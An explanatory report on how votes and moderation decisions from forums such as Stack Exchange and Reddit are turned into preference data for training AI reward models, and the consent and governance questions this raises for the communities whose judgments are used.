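# Consent and governance when online communities' votes are used to train AI models

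## What does it mean for a community's votes to become a model's values?

Members of question-and-answer sites and discussion forums vote on one another's posts, and the votes help decide which posts other readers see first. Since at least 2021, AI developers have also trained language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, using these votes as examples of what people prefer. This raises the questions of whether the members consented to this use and who should govern it.

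One example comes from Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, the well-known site for programmers. On the network's site for freelancers, someone in New York asked where a beginner who builds only the visible side of web pages could find paid work. One reply warned that a developer who refuses to learn anything about servers will struggle, and suggested starting with small changes to existing pages. Another suggested first building a portfolio by designing sample pages for family friends and volunteer groups. The first reply had 11 upvotes and the second had 8. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) prints the exchange as a training example, with the first reply marked "chosen" and the second "rejected". The researchers, from the Chinese company Alibaba and Fudan University, assembled about 15 million such pairs and used the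 result in Alibaba's own process for training language models.

A member who upvoted the warning helped in a small way to teach the model which answer is better. So did a member who upvoted the portfolio advice, but the model was taught the opposite of that member's judgment because the pair records only which reply scored higher. Votes can be years old by the time a developer uses them. Stack Overflow's blog post *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010), which urged members to vote more, appeared more than fourteen years before *WorldPM*.

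### How a preference reaches a model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it helpful, because the text includes patient explanations and abuse, working code and broken code, and a good predictor can continue any of them. Developers therefore train the model further, but nobody can write an exact formula for what people want from a response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts this difficulty at the root of the method it describes. People can usually tell which of two responses is better, though, and they find that far easier than writing a good one.

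Records of such judgments are called preference data. They usually consist of preference pairs, each containing one prompt and two responses, with one response marked as preferred. The mark means only that the response was judged better than the other. As Lambert points out, the chosen response may be wrong as long as the other is worse, and two sound answers, like those to the freelancer, can make a usable pair.

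A developer uses many such pairs to train a separate program, called a reward model or preference model, to predict a score for how much people would prefer any response, including one that no person has judged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly. In this setting, a model's "values" are the settled tendencies to answer in one way rather than another that result from this adjustment, and the program contains no list of principles drawn up by the voters.

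In the best-documented cases, forum votes enter this process early. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained reward models first on millions of pairs from public sites, then on a much smaller set of purpose-made judgments. They called the first stage preference model pre-training. The public votes helped the models learn more from a few thousand purpose-made judgments, but did not replace them. This matters for budgets because Lambert puts even a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000.

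It is unknown how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from forum votes, and the share may well be modest. Professional workforces now generate the preference data for the most popular models, according to Lambert, and developers add judgments by other AI models in proportions they do not publish. Votes can count for more in a narrower system. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model for drafting supportive replies to people who post in Reddit's mental health communities. Its developers treated upvotes and downvotes as signs of which comments members found supportive, and built 4,390 preference pairs, some of which compared members' top comments with replies the model had generated. A further round of training used human evaluations.

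### Text, votes and moderation decisions

A forum holds three kinds of material that a developer can use, and they differ in how much judgment they contain.

A model that learns to predict the text of members' posts picks up facts, vocabulary and manners of speaking, but the text alone mostly doesn't show which posts the community approved of. Some replies do express a judgment, such as those that begin by correcting the reply above them. Moderators also shape the archive before developers collect it. Wang and colleagues noticed that Stack Exchange has few extremely short answers and suspected that strict moderation had removed them.

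Votes record a community's judgments in a form that a program can count. The common measure is net votes, or upvotes minus downvotes. In an example from *What Is Reddit?*, a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. Stack Overflow's help page describes an upvote as a signal that a post is interesting, well-researched and useful, and a downvote as a signal that it is wrong, badly researched or unclear. The page also describes an upvote as a good way to thank the author, so even by the site's own account an upvote can mean more than one thing.

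Voters also respond to conduct. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) examined 50 posts from five subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), chosen because their comments had very uneven scores. Three people compared the high-scoring comments with the low-scoring ones and listed the norms that each community appeared to hold. This method relies on interpretation, and a comment may score low for reasons other than breaking a norm, but the scores evidently had enough of a pattern for the three readers to agree on a list.

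Some of the pattern in a community's votes is hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, from code and mathematical proofs to jokes. They compared how well a model could predict the judgments from written criteria alone with how well it could predict them when it also trained on the texts and judgments. The gap was widest for community votes. This gives developers a reason to want the votes, because a written rulebook of any length would leave out part of what the voters were responding to.

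A moderation decision is a direct ruling on acceptable behaviour by someone with authority over a post. On r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, a moderator may remove a comment for being hostile or for failing to challenge the original post. The moderator does not remove comments for their topic and usually replies to explain how to appeal, as *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) recounts. Removals can readily be used as training data. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers took removed comments and an equal number of surviving ones from each of 100 subreddits, and trained a separate program for each subreddit to predict what its moderators would remove. Posted rules would not have been enough for this because, according to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), they rarely capture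 all the criteria moderators apply.

Wikipedia articles don't receive votes, but editors can revert changes to them. Askell and colleagues searched the edit history for changes that editors had undone as "suspected vandalism", and paired each damaged passage with the restored one, which they labelled "better". This produced 1.4 million pairs, compared with 5.8 million from Stack Exchange votes and 1.1 million from Reddit. A single editor's decision can create a Wikipedia pair, while a forum score may combine hundreds of votes.

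### Who gives and who gets

People who write posts contribute text and get an audience and help with their own questions. On Stack Overflow they also earn points for credibility, which have in some cases helped a programmer land a job, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*. People who vote contribute their judgment and get a site where good answers are easy to find. The same person often does both, but authors and voters have different legal positions because content licences deal with what people write.

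Volunteer moderators spend time making rulings and gain influence over a place they care about. AI-generated text posted back to the forum adds to their work. Sarah Gilbert, who helps moderate the subreddit AskHistorians and studies online communities at Cornell University, told reporters that moderators have to decide whether to allow or ban a growing number of such comments. The community consists of authors, voters and moderators, most of whom work unpaid.

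The platform is the company or foundation that runs the site and sets its terms. It provides the software, servers and archive, without which there would be no votes to use. It receives advertising revenue and, more recently, fees from AI developers. At Reddit these fees are still a small part of the business. PPC Land reports that the revenue category consisting mainly of data licensing brought in $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, while total revenue for the year was $2.2 billion. Platforms also risk losing users, since a programmer who once searched Stack Overflow for an answer can now ask a chatbot that learned from it. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, has described the problem as keeping a place where people still want to post and to "get recognized" while demand for instant answers rises.

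The AI developer pays for the data if there is a contract, but often pays nothing if the data is free to download. It gets text and judgments in quantities that would be very costly to commission. Wang and colleagues, for example, report gains of 4 to 8 per cent on Alibaba's in-house evaluations when they added their vote-trained model to the process.

Users of the finished model pay a subscription or accept the developer's terms, and get answers shaped in part by people they have never met. Whether those answers suit them depends on how well their needs match the community's. Someone who asks a general chatbot about weight loss has not chosen between a medical advice forum and a peer support group, though the question calls for quite different replies in each (Gerard and Volkova, 2026, *Density-Guided Response Optimization*).

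### How the data leaves the forum

A data dump is a file of a site's public content that anyone can download in bulk. Askell and colleagues took their pairs from dumps of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

An API is an interface through which programs request a site's data. The platform sets the terms of access and chooses which data to reveal. Reddit's API returns only a comment's net score, so, as *CommunityBench* (2026) points out, a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes looks the same as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes, although the community is far more divided over the second.

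CC BY-SA is a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse, including commercial reuse, as long as the reuser gives credit and keeps the same licence. For example, *Binary planets that are not tidally locked*, a question on the site Codidact that first appeared on Stack Exchange, ends with a link to the original and the name of the licence.

In a data licensing deal, a platform sells an AI developer access to its content. Stack Overflow and Reddit have both made such deals with Google and OpenAI. Members protested afterwards, and some tried to delete what they had written.

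### Agreement and a say

Spangher and colleagues describe the judgments in their collection as "found" rather than "elicited". In their work the distinction is technical, but it also helps explain why consent is difficult here. An annotator hired to compare two responses knows what the comparison is for, whereas a community member who upvotes an answer about freelancing is helping other readers find it or thanking the person who wrote it. Gerard and Volkova, who train models on what communities accept, warn that such acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent". They are thinking mainly of people whom a community's norms leave out or overrule, but the warning applies at least as well to voters who may never have heard that their votes could be used to train a model.

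One question is whether these people agreed to have their writing and votes used to train a model. That depends on what the terms and licences covered at the time, and on whether accepting terms amounts to agreeing to this use. The other question is whether they should have a say in how developers use their judgments. Consent doesn't settle that, because someone can consent to a use and have no influence over it. Askell and colleagues themselves observed that the choice of who provides feedback data "has broad implications". A platform may consult its members and then do as it likes, or it may give them a binding say that neither it nor the developer can simply override. Members without that power can still attempt a data strike, a joint refusal to supply data or volunteer work until a policy changes.

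Stack Overflow's own description of voting makes it hard to dismiss the question of whether members should have a say in how their votes are used. In 2010 the company told members that its sites were meant to be "a sort of representative democracy", with voting as the main way the community governed them day to day. Votes gave authors reputation, and reputation gave them powers to edit and to close questions, so voters chose the people who ran the site. That description did not cover what the company or anyone else might later do with the voting record.

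## How are forum votes turned into a training signal, and how widely is it done?

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, but forums store vote counts. To turn counts into pairs, a developer has to decide how much weight to give an upvote, whether some members' votes count for more than others', and which answers to compare. Voters take no part in these decisions, and developers have made them in different ways.

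### From counts to pairs

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published an early method for turning Stack Exchange votes into a training signal. They scored each answer by adding one to its number of upvotes, taking the base-2 logarithm and rounding to the nearest whole number, so each extra point required roughly twice as many votes. An answer gained another point if the asker had marked it as accepted. Answers with negative votes scored −1, so "upvotes" presumably meant upvotes minus downvotes. For each question, they then sampled two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one "better".

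Suppose the asker accepted an answer that has 14 upvotes. The base-2 logarithm of 15 is about 3.9, which rounds to 4, and acceptance adds 1, for a score of 5. Another answer to the same question has 3 upvotes and was not accepted. The logarithm of 4 is 2, so it scores 2. The two answers form a pair with the accepted one ranked higher, and the scores are then discarded.

The logarithm makes each additional vote count for less. Because the scores are rounded, answers with 10 and 11 votes get different scores and can form a pair, but answers with 22 and 44 votes can't because they get the same score.

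Acceptance by the asker counts for more than the added 1 suggests, because adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm has the same effect as doubling the number inside it, here (1 + upvotes). An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores the same as an unaccepted one with 15, and an accepted answer with 99 upvotes scores the same as an unaccepted one with 199. The asker knows whether the answer worked, which is a reason to give acceptance this much weight. But the asker didn't know the answer beforehand, and the voters may include people who can see what is wrong with it.

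Wang and colleagues at Alibaba used plain net votes and counted acceptance as one extra upvote. If an accepted answer has 7 votes and an unaccepted one has 10, the accepted answer scores higher under Anthropic's recipe (4 to 3) but lower under Alibaba's (8 to 10). The same votes and acceptance would therefore train the two reward models to prefer opposite answers.

Reddit has no comparable mark of acceptance, so Askell and colleagues paired comment threads that differed only in the last comment and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. The final mixture also included the pairs from reverted Wikipedia edits, and about 70 per cent of it came from Stack Exchange.

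### From pairs to a score

The score that a reward model gives an answer is called its reward. Something has to connect these scores to the labels on the pairs, and the usual choice is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If answer A has reward a and answer B has reward b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

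If responses A and B have equal rewards, the probability that people prefer A is one half. If the model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and that probability is about 0.77.

Training then compares this prediction with the label and computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the voters put A higher, the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If they put B higher, the loss is about 1.46, because the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.23. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, which raises the rewards of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Pairs that the model predicted worse have a stronger effect on the adjustment. In this example, the effect is more than three times as strong if the voters put B higher.

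The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself and can't be converted back into votes. The pairs also leave out the vote margin, so an answer that beat another by 11 votes to 8 produces the same kind of pair as one that beat another by 1,100 to 8. Wang and colleagues tested whether this wastes information by training separate models on pairs whose answers were 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and 11 or more votes apart. They saw no significant difference. The model trained on the narrowest margins did worst on one benchmark, with 79.9 per cent against about 85, but best on another, so a lead of one or two votes seems to be about as useful for training as a lead of 11 or more.

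Paid annotators can be asked how strongly they prefer one response to another. Meta had its annotators mark whether the better response was significantly, slightly or only negligibly better. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta then subtracted a margin inside the loss so that the model had to score clearly unequal responses further apart.

### What the extra training stage gained

Before training, Askell and colleagues also replaced each pair, A above B, with two comparisons. In one, the model had to score the text of A higher with the word "GOOD" in front than with "BAD" in front. In the other, it had to score the text of B higher with "BAD" in front than with "GOOD". The model therefore learned to classify posts as good or bad instead of ranking them.

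Models that started from good/bad labels did better than models that started from ranked pairs, which surprised some of the researchers. After further training on 500 purpose-made pairs, the models that started from labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate. With 5,000 purpose-made pairs, the advantage was 2 points. This is probably because a forum's ranking of answers differs from, say, a ranking of news summaries, so a model that has learned the forum's ranking too well has to unlearn it.

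They tested this idea on 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary order. The more they scrambled the order used for pre-training, the less pre-training helped, and beyond a certain point it hurt performance. Pre-training on good/bad labels worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order. In effect, the procedure discards some of the detail in a community's judgments so that the rest will carry over to other tasks.

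The researchers tested the stage as a whole on models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured accuracy on ranking summaries, choosing sensible continuations of everyday events, and five sets of ethical judgments. With 500 purpose-made pairs, the stage significantly improved only models above roughly a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, large models benefited less. The researchers plotted these gains but gave no single figure for them.

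Models improved consistently only when they were trained both on comparisons based on the votes and to reproduce the better posts word by word. Training on the comparisons alone usually left a model worse off than skipping the stage, though it helped somewhat when purpose-made data was very scarce. Training only to reproduce the better posts made almost no difference. The researchers suspected that a model trained on comparisons alone picks up trivial cues such as length, and that having to reproduce the text forces it to learn something more substantial. This matters for consent because the developer was using both the voters' judgments and the posters' words, and would have gained little from either alone.

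### Fifteen million pairs at Alibaba

Anthropic's experiments left open whether more votes would keep improving reward models, and Wang and colleagues set out to test this. They first compared forums by training the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora (a general question-and-answer site). They then measured how often each version picked the better of two responses in five collections of tests, where guessing would be right half the time. The Stack Exchange version did best in all five. On RewardBench, a widely used collection, it scored 84.4 per cent, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training on votes from the mathematics site alone gave 83.3 per cent, even though the tests also covered ordinary conversation and safety.

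They then gathered every Stack Exchange pair they could. Most posts have only one reply and many replies have no votes, so a large part of the archive produces no pairs. They ended up with about 15 million pairs and used them to train models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

Whether more data helped depended on the test. On adversarial tests, where the model had to spot a reply with a planted factual error or a well-written one that missed the point, all three models improved steadily. On the six objective tests, where a correct answer exists, the results depended on model size. The smallest model showed no benefit on any of them, the middle one improved weakly on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved throughout. On subjective tests, which measured agreement with the preferences of website visitors, trained annotators or another AI model, performance levelled off quickly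 or declined.

The researchers think stylistic preferences explain part of this. Early in training, the model had mostly learned that longer answers win. It correctly predicted the voters' choice in 82 per cent of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but in only 57 per cent of pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. With more training, it relied less on length and got better at predicting when the shorter answer would win, while some of the test raters still favoured longer answers. Correcting for length and formatting narrowed the gap between the model and the raters, but even then, training on more votes didn't help.

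In one of their examples, a visitor to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two chatbots, asked whether a + c always divides b + d when a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The visitor preferred an answer that "proved" the false statement. The vote-trained model gave that answer a reward of −1.84 and the answer with the counterexample 0.76. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those rewards imply a probability of about 0.93 that the correct answer is preferred. The researchers picked this case, which is especially favourable to the forum, so it is weak evidence of how often such disagreements occur, but it fits the general pattern. The model learned a good deal from Stack Exchange votes about telling sound answers from unsound ones, and much less about what people outside the community like.

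A developer can also overrule the voters before training starts. Suspecting that forum votes were noisy, Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to score each pair of answers and discarded the pairs where the rejected answer scored higher. This raised the Quora model's result on RewardBench from 69.0 to 85.4 per cent and barely changed the Stack Exchange model's. They also trained models on discarded pairs, and these models were wrong about as consistently as the others were right. They took this as a sign that the discarded votes expressed real preferences and decided against filtering. The result is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because training on pairs that contradict a good reward model will naturally produce a model that contradicts it too. But their practical worry still holds, since this kind of filtering keeps only the votes that agree with an earlier model, and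 the final product may still be described as trained on human preferences.

The vote-trained model was meant as a starting point for further training on purpose-made comparisons, and it helped most when there were few of them. With about 7,000 comparisons, starting from it raised the largest model's accuracy on a coding test from 60.8 to 69.3 per cent. With about 800,000, accuracy on the same test rose from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent, and some other results fell slightly.

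The most practical test was in Alibaba's internal RLHF process. The reported gains of 4 to 8 per cent apply to three of the five in-house evaluations: creative writing, instruction following and code. Scores rose by 2.3 points in mathematics and 1.1 points in open-ended question answering. Alibaba trained both models on its in-house preference data, which the forum votes supplemented.

### Ready-made datasets, and what Llama 2 did with them

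Developers no longer have to build such pairs from scratch. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), from 2022, contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Early comments collect more votes simply because more people see them, so SHP includes a pair only if the comment with more votes was also the later one. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), contains millions of pairs.

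Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models and datasets, hosts *StackExchange Paired*, a Stack Exchange dataset with between 10 and 100 million rows and at most ten pairs from any one question. PyTorch's *stack_exchange_paired_dataset*, a function in a popular library for training models, loads the dataset with a single command, so a student can train on votes from the entire Stack Exchange network without visiting any of its sites.

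Researchers use these collections. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) includes 93,301 pairs from SHP in its recipe for an open reward model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses votes from four subreddits, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, as its data, and grades the results with a reward model trained on SHP. Reddit votes can therefore affect which training method is judged successful, as well as what a model learns.

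The best-documented use by a major developer is in Meta's Llama 2, a family of models that anyone could download. The *Llama 2* paper lists a pool of 2,919,326 comparisons, including 1,038,480 from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP. Comparisons based on forum votes made up 38 per cent of the pool, Meta's own annotators supplied 49 per cent, and other public datasets supplied the rest.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness data plus a sample from its safety data and the public datasets, but did not say how much of that sample came from forums. Helpfulness data of every kind made up only about a tenth of the safety model's training data. Meta first used the public datasets while it was still collecting its own annotations. It kept them because they did no visible harm and might make it harder for the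 language model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Meta's tests also give some idea of how closely Reddit votes match the judgments of paid annotators. A public reward model trained on SHP predicted held-out Reddit votes correctly 75.7 per cent of the time, but agreed with Meta's annotators on helpfulness only 52.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Those comparisons were difficult, and Meta's own helpfulness model scored just 63.2 per cent on them. On Anthropic's test of harmlessness, the Reddit-trained model scored 34.2 per cent, so it usually gave the higher reward to the response that annotators had found more harmful. People on r/askbaking vote for comments that are useful to bakers, so there is no reason to expect their votes to teach a model when to refuse a request.

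### Keeping communities apart

All of these methods train one reward model on the votes of many communities. Where communities disagree, the model's scores tend to match the larger community's preferences or fall somewhere in between. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix this by putting the subreddit's name in front of each question. The training data can then rank the same two comments on immigration one way for a liberal forum and the opposite way for r/Conservative without contradiction.

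They collected 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. As in SHP, the preferred comment had to be the later one, and it also needed at least twice as many votes. Including the subreddit as an input made reward models only slightly more accurate, by about one percentage point for history and for gender, and by almost nothing for science, where communities have less to disagree about.

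The effect was clearer when they trained language models on the pairs directly. GPT-4 judged which response would get more upvotes in a given subreddit, and the model given the subreddit's name beat the one without it in 55 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the topic. Giving it the wrong name made its responses worse. Human raters preferred the responses written with the name in 46.5 per cent of cases and those written without it in 37.1 per cent, with the rest tied. For r/Conservative, the figures were 50.6 and 27.6 per cent. However, most of these raters were not regular members. The researchers couldn't recruit enough regular members, so they looked for people who resembled them and had newcomers browse the subreddit for a few minutes.

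This approach is useful for governance because it keeps each community's preferences identifiable. A developer could in principle ask r/AskHistorians about the behaviour that carries its name, which is hardly possible once its votes have been averaged with those of other communities. But that behaviour reflects the preferences of whoever wins the vote there. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each subreddit as if its members agreed, and that it could reinforce echo chambers and marginalise people whose views differ from the majority's.

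### Preferences without votes

A developer may not need votes at all. Gerard and Volkova infer what a community prefers from the replies it accepts and leaves up. Their method, Density-Guided Response Optimization, converts every reply into a long list of numbers, chosen so that replies with similar meanings lie close together. Given a new question, it finds the 150 most similar earlier discussions. It labels a candidate reply "preferred" if many replies from those discussions lie near it, since it then resembles what the community usually accepts, and "rejected" if few do. The method then trains a language model on the resulting pairs.

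To check whether crowding is related to preference, they compared it with SHP's votes in seven subreddits. The reply in the more crowded area had more votes in 57 to 72 per cent of cases. A reward model trained on the votes themselves correctly predicted the reply with more votes in 65 to 80 per cent. The crowding method therefore recovers part of the information in the votes, and it was more accurate where the vote was more lopsided.

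They then applied it to communities without preference pairs, including support groups for people with eating disorders and Russian-language forums that document armed conflict. AI judges preferred the resulting output to that of an unadapted model in 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons. Against a model simply trained on the community's posts, the rate fell to between 54 and 58 per cent in the results table, though the paper's text gives the figure for eating disorder groups on Reddit as 58.8 instead of 53.8. Experts checked 200 sampled examples, and their rankings correlated strongly with the AI judges'.

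The choice of communities makes consent an acute problem. Gerard and Volkova point out that asking people with eating disorders to compare responses could distress them again and raises its own consent problems. They worked with clinicians and had approval from an ethics board. Inferring preferences from old posts spares members that distress, but it also means that nobody asks them. It also weakens a possible safeguard, because a developer with access to the posts could still train on them even if the platform hid its vote counts and members stopped voting.

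### How much forum votes weigh now

As late as 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that AI developers had "rarely" made effective use of forum votes at scale, and named Anthropic's 2021 work as one of the few attempts. Their own project shows that a large developer still thought forum votes were worth using, and they describe other forums and social media as untapped sources.

Developers have several alternatives to forum votes. They can pay annotators to judge responses from the model being trained, which old forum votes don't cover. Meta considered such judgments essential because a reward model loses accuracy as the language model changes. AI models can produce judgments more cheaply than annotators, and *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a public set of about a million AI-generated preferences alongside SHP's 385,000. Developers can also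 learn from the people who use their chatbots. But the published recipes for Llama 2's reward models don't list such ratings separately, and Alibaba's researchers describe the other data in their RLHF process only as "in-house", so it is no easier to establish how much developers rely on user feedback than how much they rely on forum votes.

For some tasks, developers no longer need anyone's preferences, because a program can run code to see whether it works, or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, and reward the model accordingly. Wang and colleagues observe that such checks now cover much of mathematics and coding, and that reward models remain necessary mainly where quality is a matter of judgment. Training on more forum votes made reward models steadily better at recognising correct answers, which automatic checks can now often do, but no better at matching subjective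 preferences, for which developers still need reward models. The gain of about 4.5 points in creative writing suggests that the votes still have some value for subjective tasks.

Developers' own documents don't settle how widely forum votes are used for training. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of models over three years. The companies mostly explained how annotators compare responses, but gave little detail about who the annotators were or how the companies selected prompts and filtered data. The paper also found that recent documents often don't disclose how the companies collected human feedback, and that the companies increasingly rely on data generated by AI models. Llama 2's table of sources, published in 2023, therefore documents Meta's choices at the time but is a poor guide to what any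 company does in 2026.

Stack Overflow advertises more than 58 million questions and answers to AI developers, "with feedback signals from users and moderators". The company evidently regards its members' judgments as part of what it sells, but it doesn't state in the advertisement whether buyers train reward models on them, use them to select good text or ignore them. Members can look up their old answers in the public datasets, but they have no comparable record for commercial chatbots. They therefore cannot tell whether their votes were used in training one, how heavily those votes counted, or whether a filter removed them because they conflicted with an earlier model's scores.

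## Whose judgment do the votes record?

Developers choose which communities' votes to use in training a reward model. When Askell and colleagues made training pairs from Reddit, they used only a "whitelist" of 50 subreddits that they believed to have "the highest data quality". They didn't explain how they judged quality or describe any attempt to consult the communities, including those left off the list.

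The list includes r/askscience, r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview, but also r/SkincareAddiction, r/boardgames and r/malefashionadvice. All 50 subreddits are in English, and none is devoted to politics, religion or a particular country. A team that wants a helpful assistant has good reason to favour forums where people explain things and give practical advice. Still, the choice meant that votes on gardening tips had a small influence on the model while votes in forums about a faith or a city had none.

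The researchers had a different reason for leaving out r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask readers who was in the wrong. It overlaps with Commonsense Morality, one of the sets of ethical judgments they used in the next stage of training and testing, so including it could have made the results harder to interpret. This was sound experimental practice, but it meant that a forum whose members vote specifically on right and wrong was excluded for a reason unrelated to how well they judge.

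### Who can vote, and who does

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,511 American adults, found that a quarter of them use Reddit. The share is 40 per cent among people under 30 and 6 per cent among those aged 65 and over. It is 36 per cent among college graduates and 12 per cent among people who went no further than high school. Among Democrats and people who lean towards them, 32 per cent use the site, compared with 20 per cent of their Republican counterparts.

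Men and women use Reddit at similar rates, 27 and 23 per cent, but men make up 67 per cent of the people who regularly get news there, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). Neither survey measured who votes. If voters resemble the regular news readers more than the occasional visitors, they are less like the general public than Reddit's users as a whole are.

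Reddit's audience has also changed since developers collected some of the votes. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports that 18 per cent of American adults used Reddit in 2021, the year Anthropic published its method, though Pew has since changed how it conducts its surveys. In Britain, three in five people online now come across the site, up from a third in 2023, according to figures from the communications regulator Ofcom reported in Savage's *Reddit beats TikTok to be UK's fourth most popular platform* (2026). Many of these people can't vote, because only registered users can.

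Even among people who can vote, perhaps only a few do. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) uses the researcher Eric Gilbert's phrase "widespread underprovision of votes" and compares the problem to the 1-9-90 rule, a rule of thumb that 1 per cent of an online community's members create most of the content, 9 per cent contribute occasionally and 90 per cent only read. The paper suggests that voting may be even more concentrated, but it treats the rule as an anecdote, and the rule is not a sound estimate of how many visitors vote.

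Stack Overflow has traditionally required 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, as it explained when it relaxed the rule (Stack Overflow, 2025). Because members earn reputation from upvotes, earlier voters helped decide who could vote next. Newer members with at least 15 points but fewer than 125 could raise a post's score but not lower it. Net votes combine upvotes and downvotes as if the same people could cast both.

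In July, Stack Overflow (2025) reported that tens of thousands of people a month were trying to vote on the site without enough reputation, and it proposed free votes as a remedy. Free votes count towards a post's score but give its author no reputation, and each eligible user can cast up to five a week. By November 2025, the company had used free votes to open voting to all users. Anthropic's pairs from 2021 and Meta's from 2023 predate the change, so any Stack Overflow votes in them came from members who had already met the reputation thresholds.

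### What one early vote can do

Members usually see a post's score before they vote on it, and the score influences them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured this on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 new comments a false upvote, gave others a false downvote and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. Because the researchers assigned the false votes at random, differences in comment quality can't explain the result.

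False downvotes attracted more downvotes but also prompted other readers to correct them with upvotes. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive but not significant.

The herding also depended on the topic. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that it appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in information technology, economics, general news or "fun". This is mildly reassuring about Stack Overflow, although comments on technology news are very different from answers to programming questions.

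Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, then checked its score four days later. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11 per cent on average and a downvote lowered it by 5 per cent, excluding the researchers' own vote. In a separate test on 96,486 comments, an upvote had no clear effect on the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37 per cent. Reddit users evidently didn't rush to correct unfair downvotes as readers of the other site had.

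The result for comments matters most here because developers usually build their Reddit pairs from comments. If two comments would otherwise finish with 11 and 8 points, a 37 per cent drop would leave the first with about 7, and the training pair would then rank the second higher. This example uses the average effect, which may not be typical because a few comments with enormous scores strongly influence the averages. The comments also came from fast-rising posts on the front page, where a score has more room to grow than in a quiet thread.

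Voters may not notice any of this. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own.

Purely random herding does limited damage to a reward model. If luck decides which of two comments gets the first downvote, the effect on the votes is unrelated to what the comments say, so it adds noise to the training data without teaching the model a bias. The model can learn a bias only if it affects the votes and also leaves some trace in the text.

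Timing could affect both the votes a comment gets and what it says. Early comments have an advantage, and Reddit probably increases it by showing only the top 200 comments by default, since popular posts often attract thousands. People probably also write different comments when they reply quickly than they would if they took an hour. SHP includes only pairs in which the later comment scored higher, but Askell and colleagues describe no similar safeguard for their Reddit pairs.

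### Jokes, swearing and inside references

Humour and tone show in a comment's text, and communities reward them differently. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested in *VASTU* whether language models can recognise what a particular community values. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, seven of which were also on Anthropic's list. Half the comments had scores in the top 5 per cent for their subreddit, and the other half had scores in the bottom 70 per cent. The models had to tell the two groups apart.

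The researchers measured success by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks a high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-4o did best among general-purpose models working from instructions alone, but it reached 0.62 only when given a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to. Much smaller models did better after training on the votes. A text classifier trained separately for each subreddit averaged 0.74.

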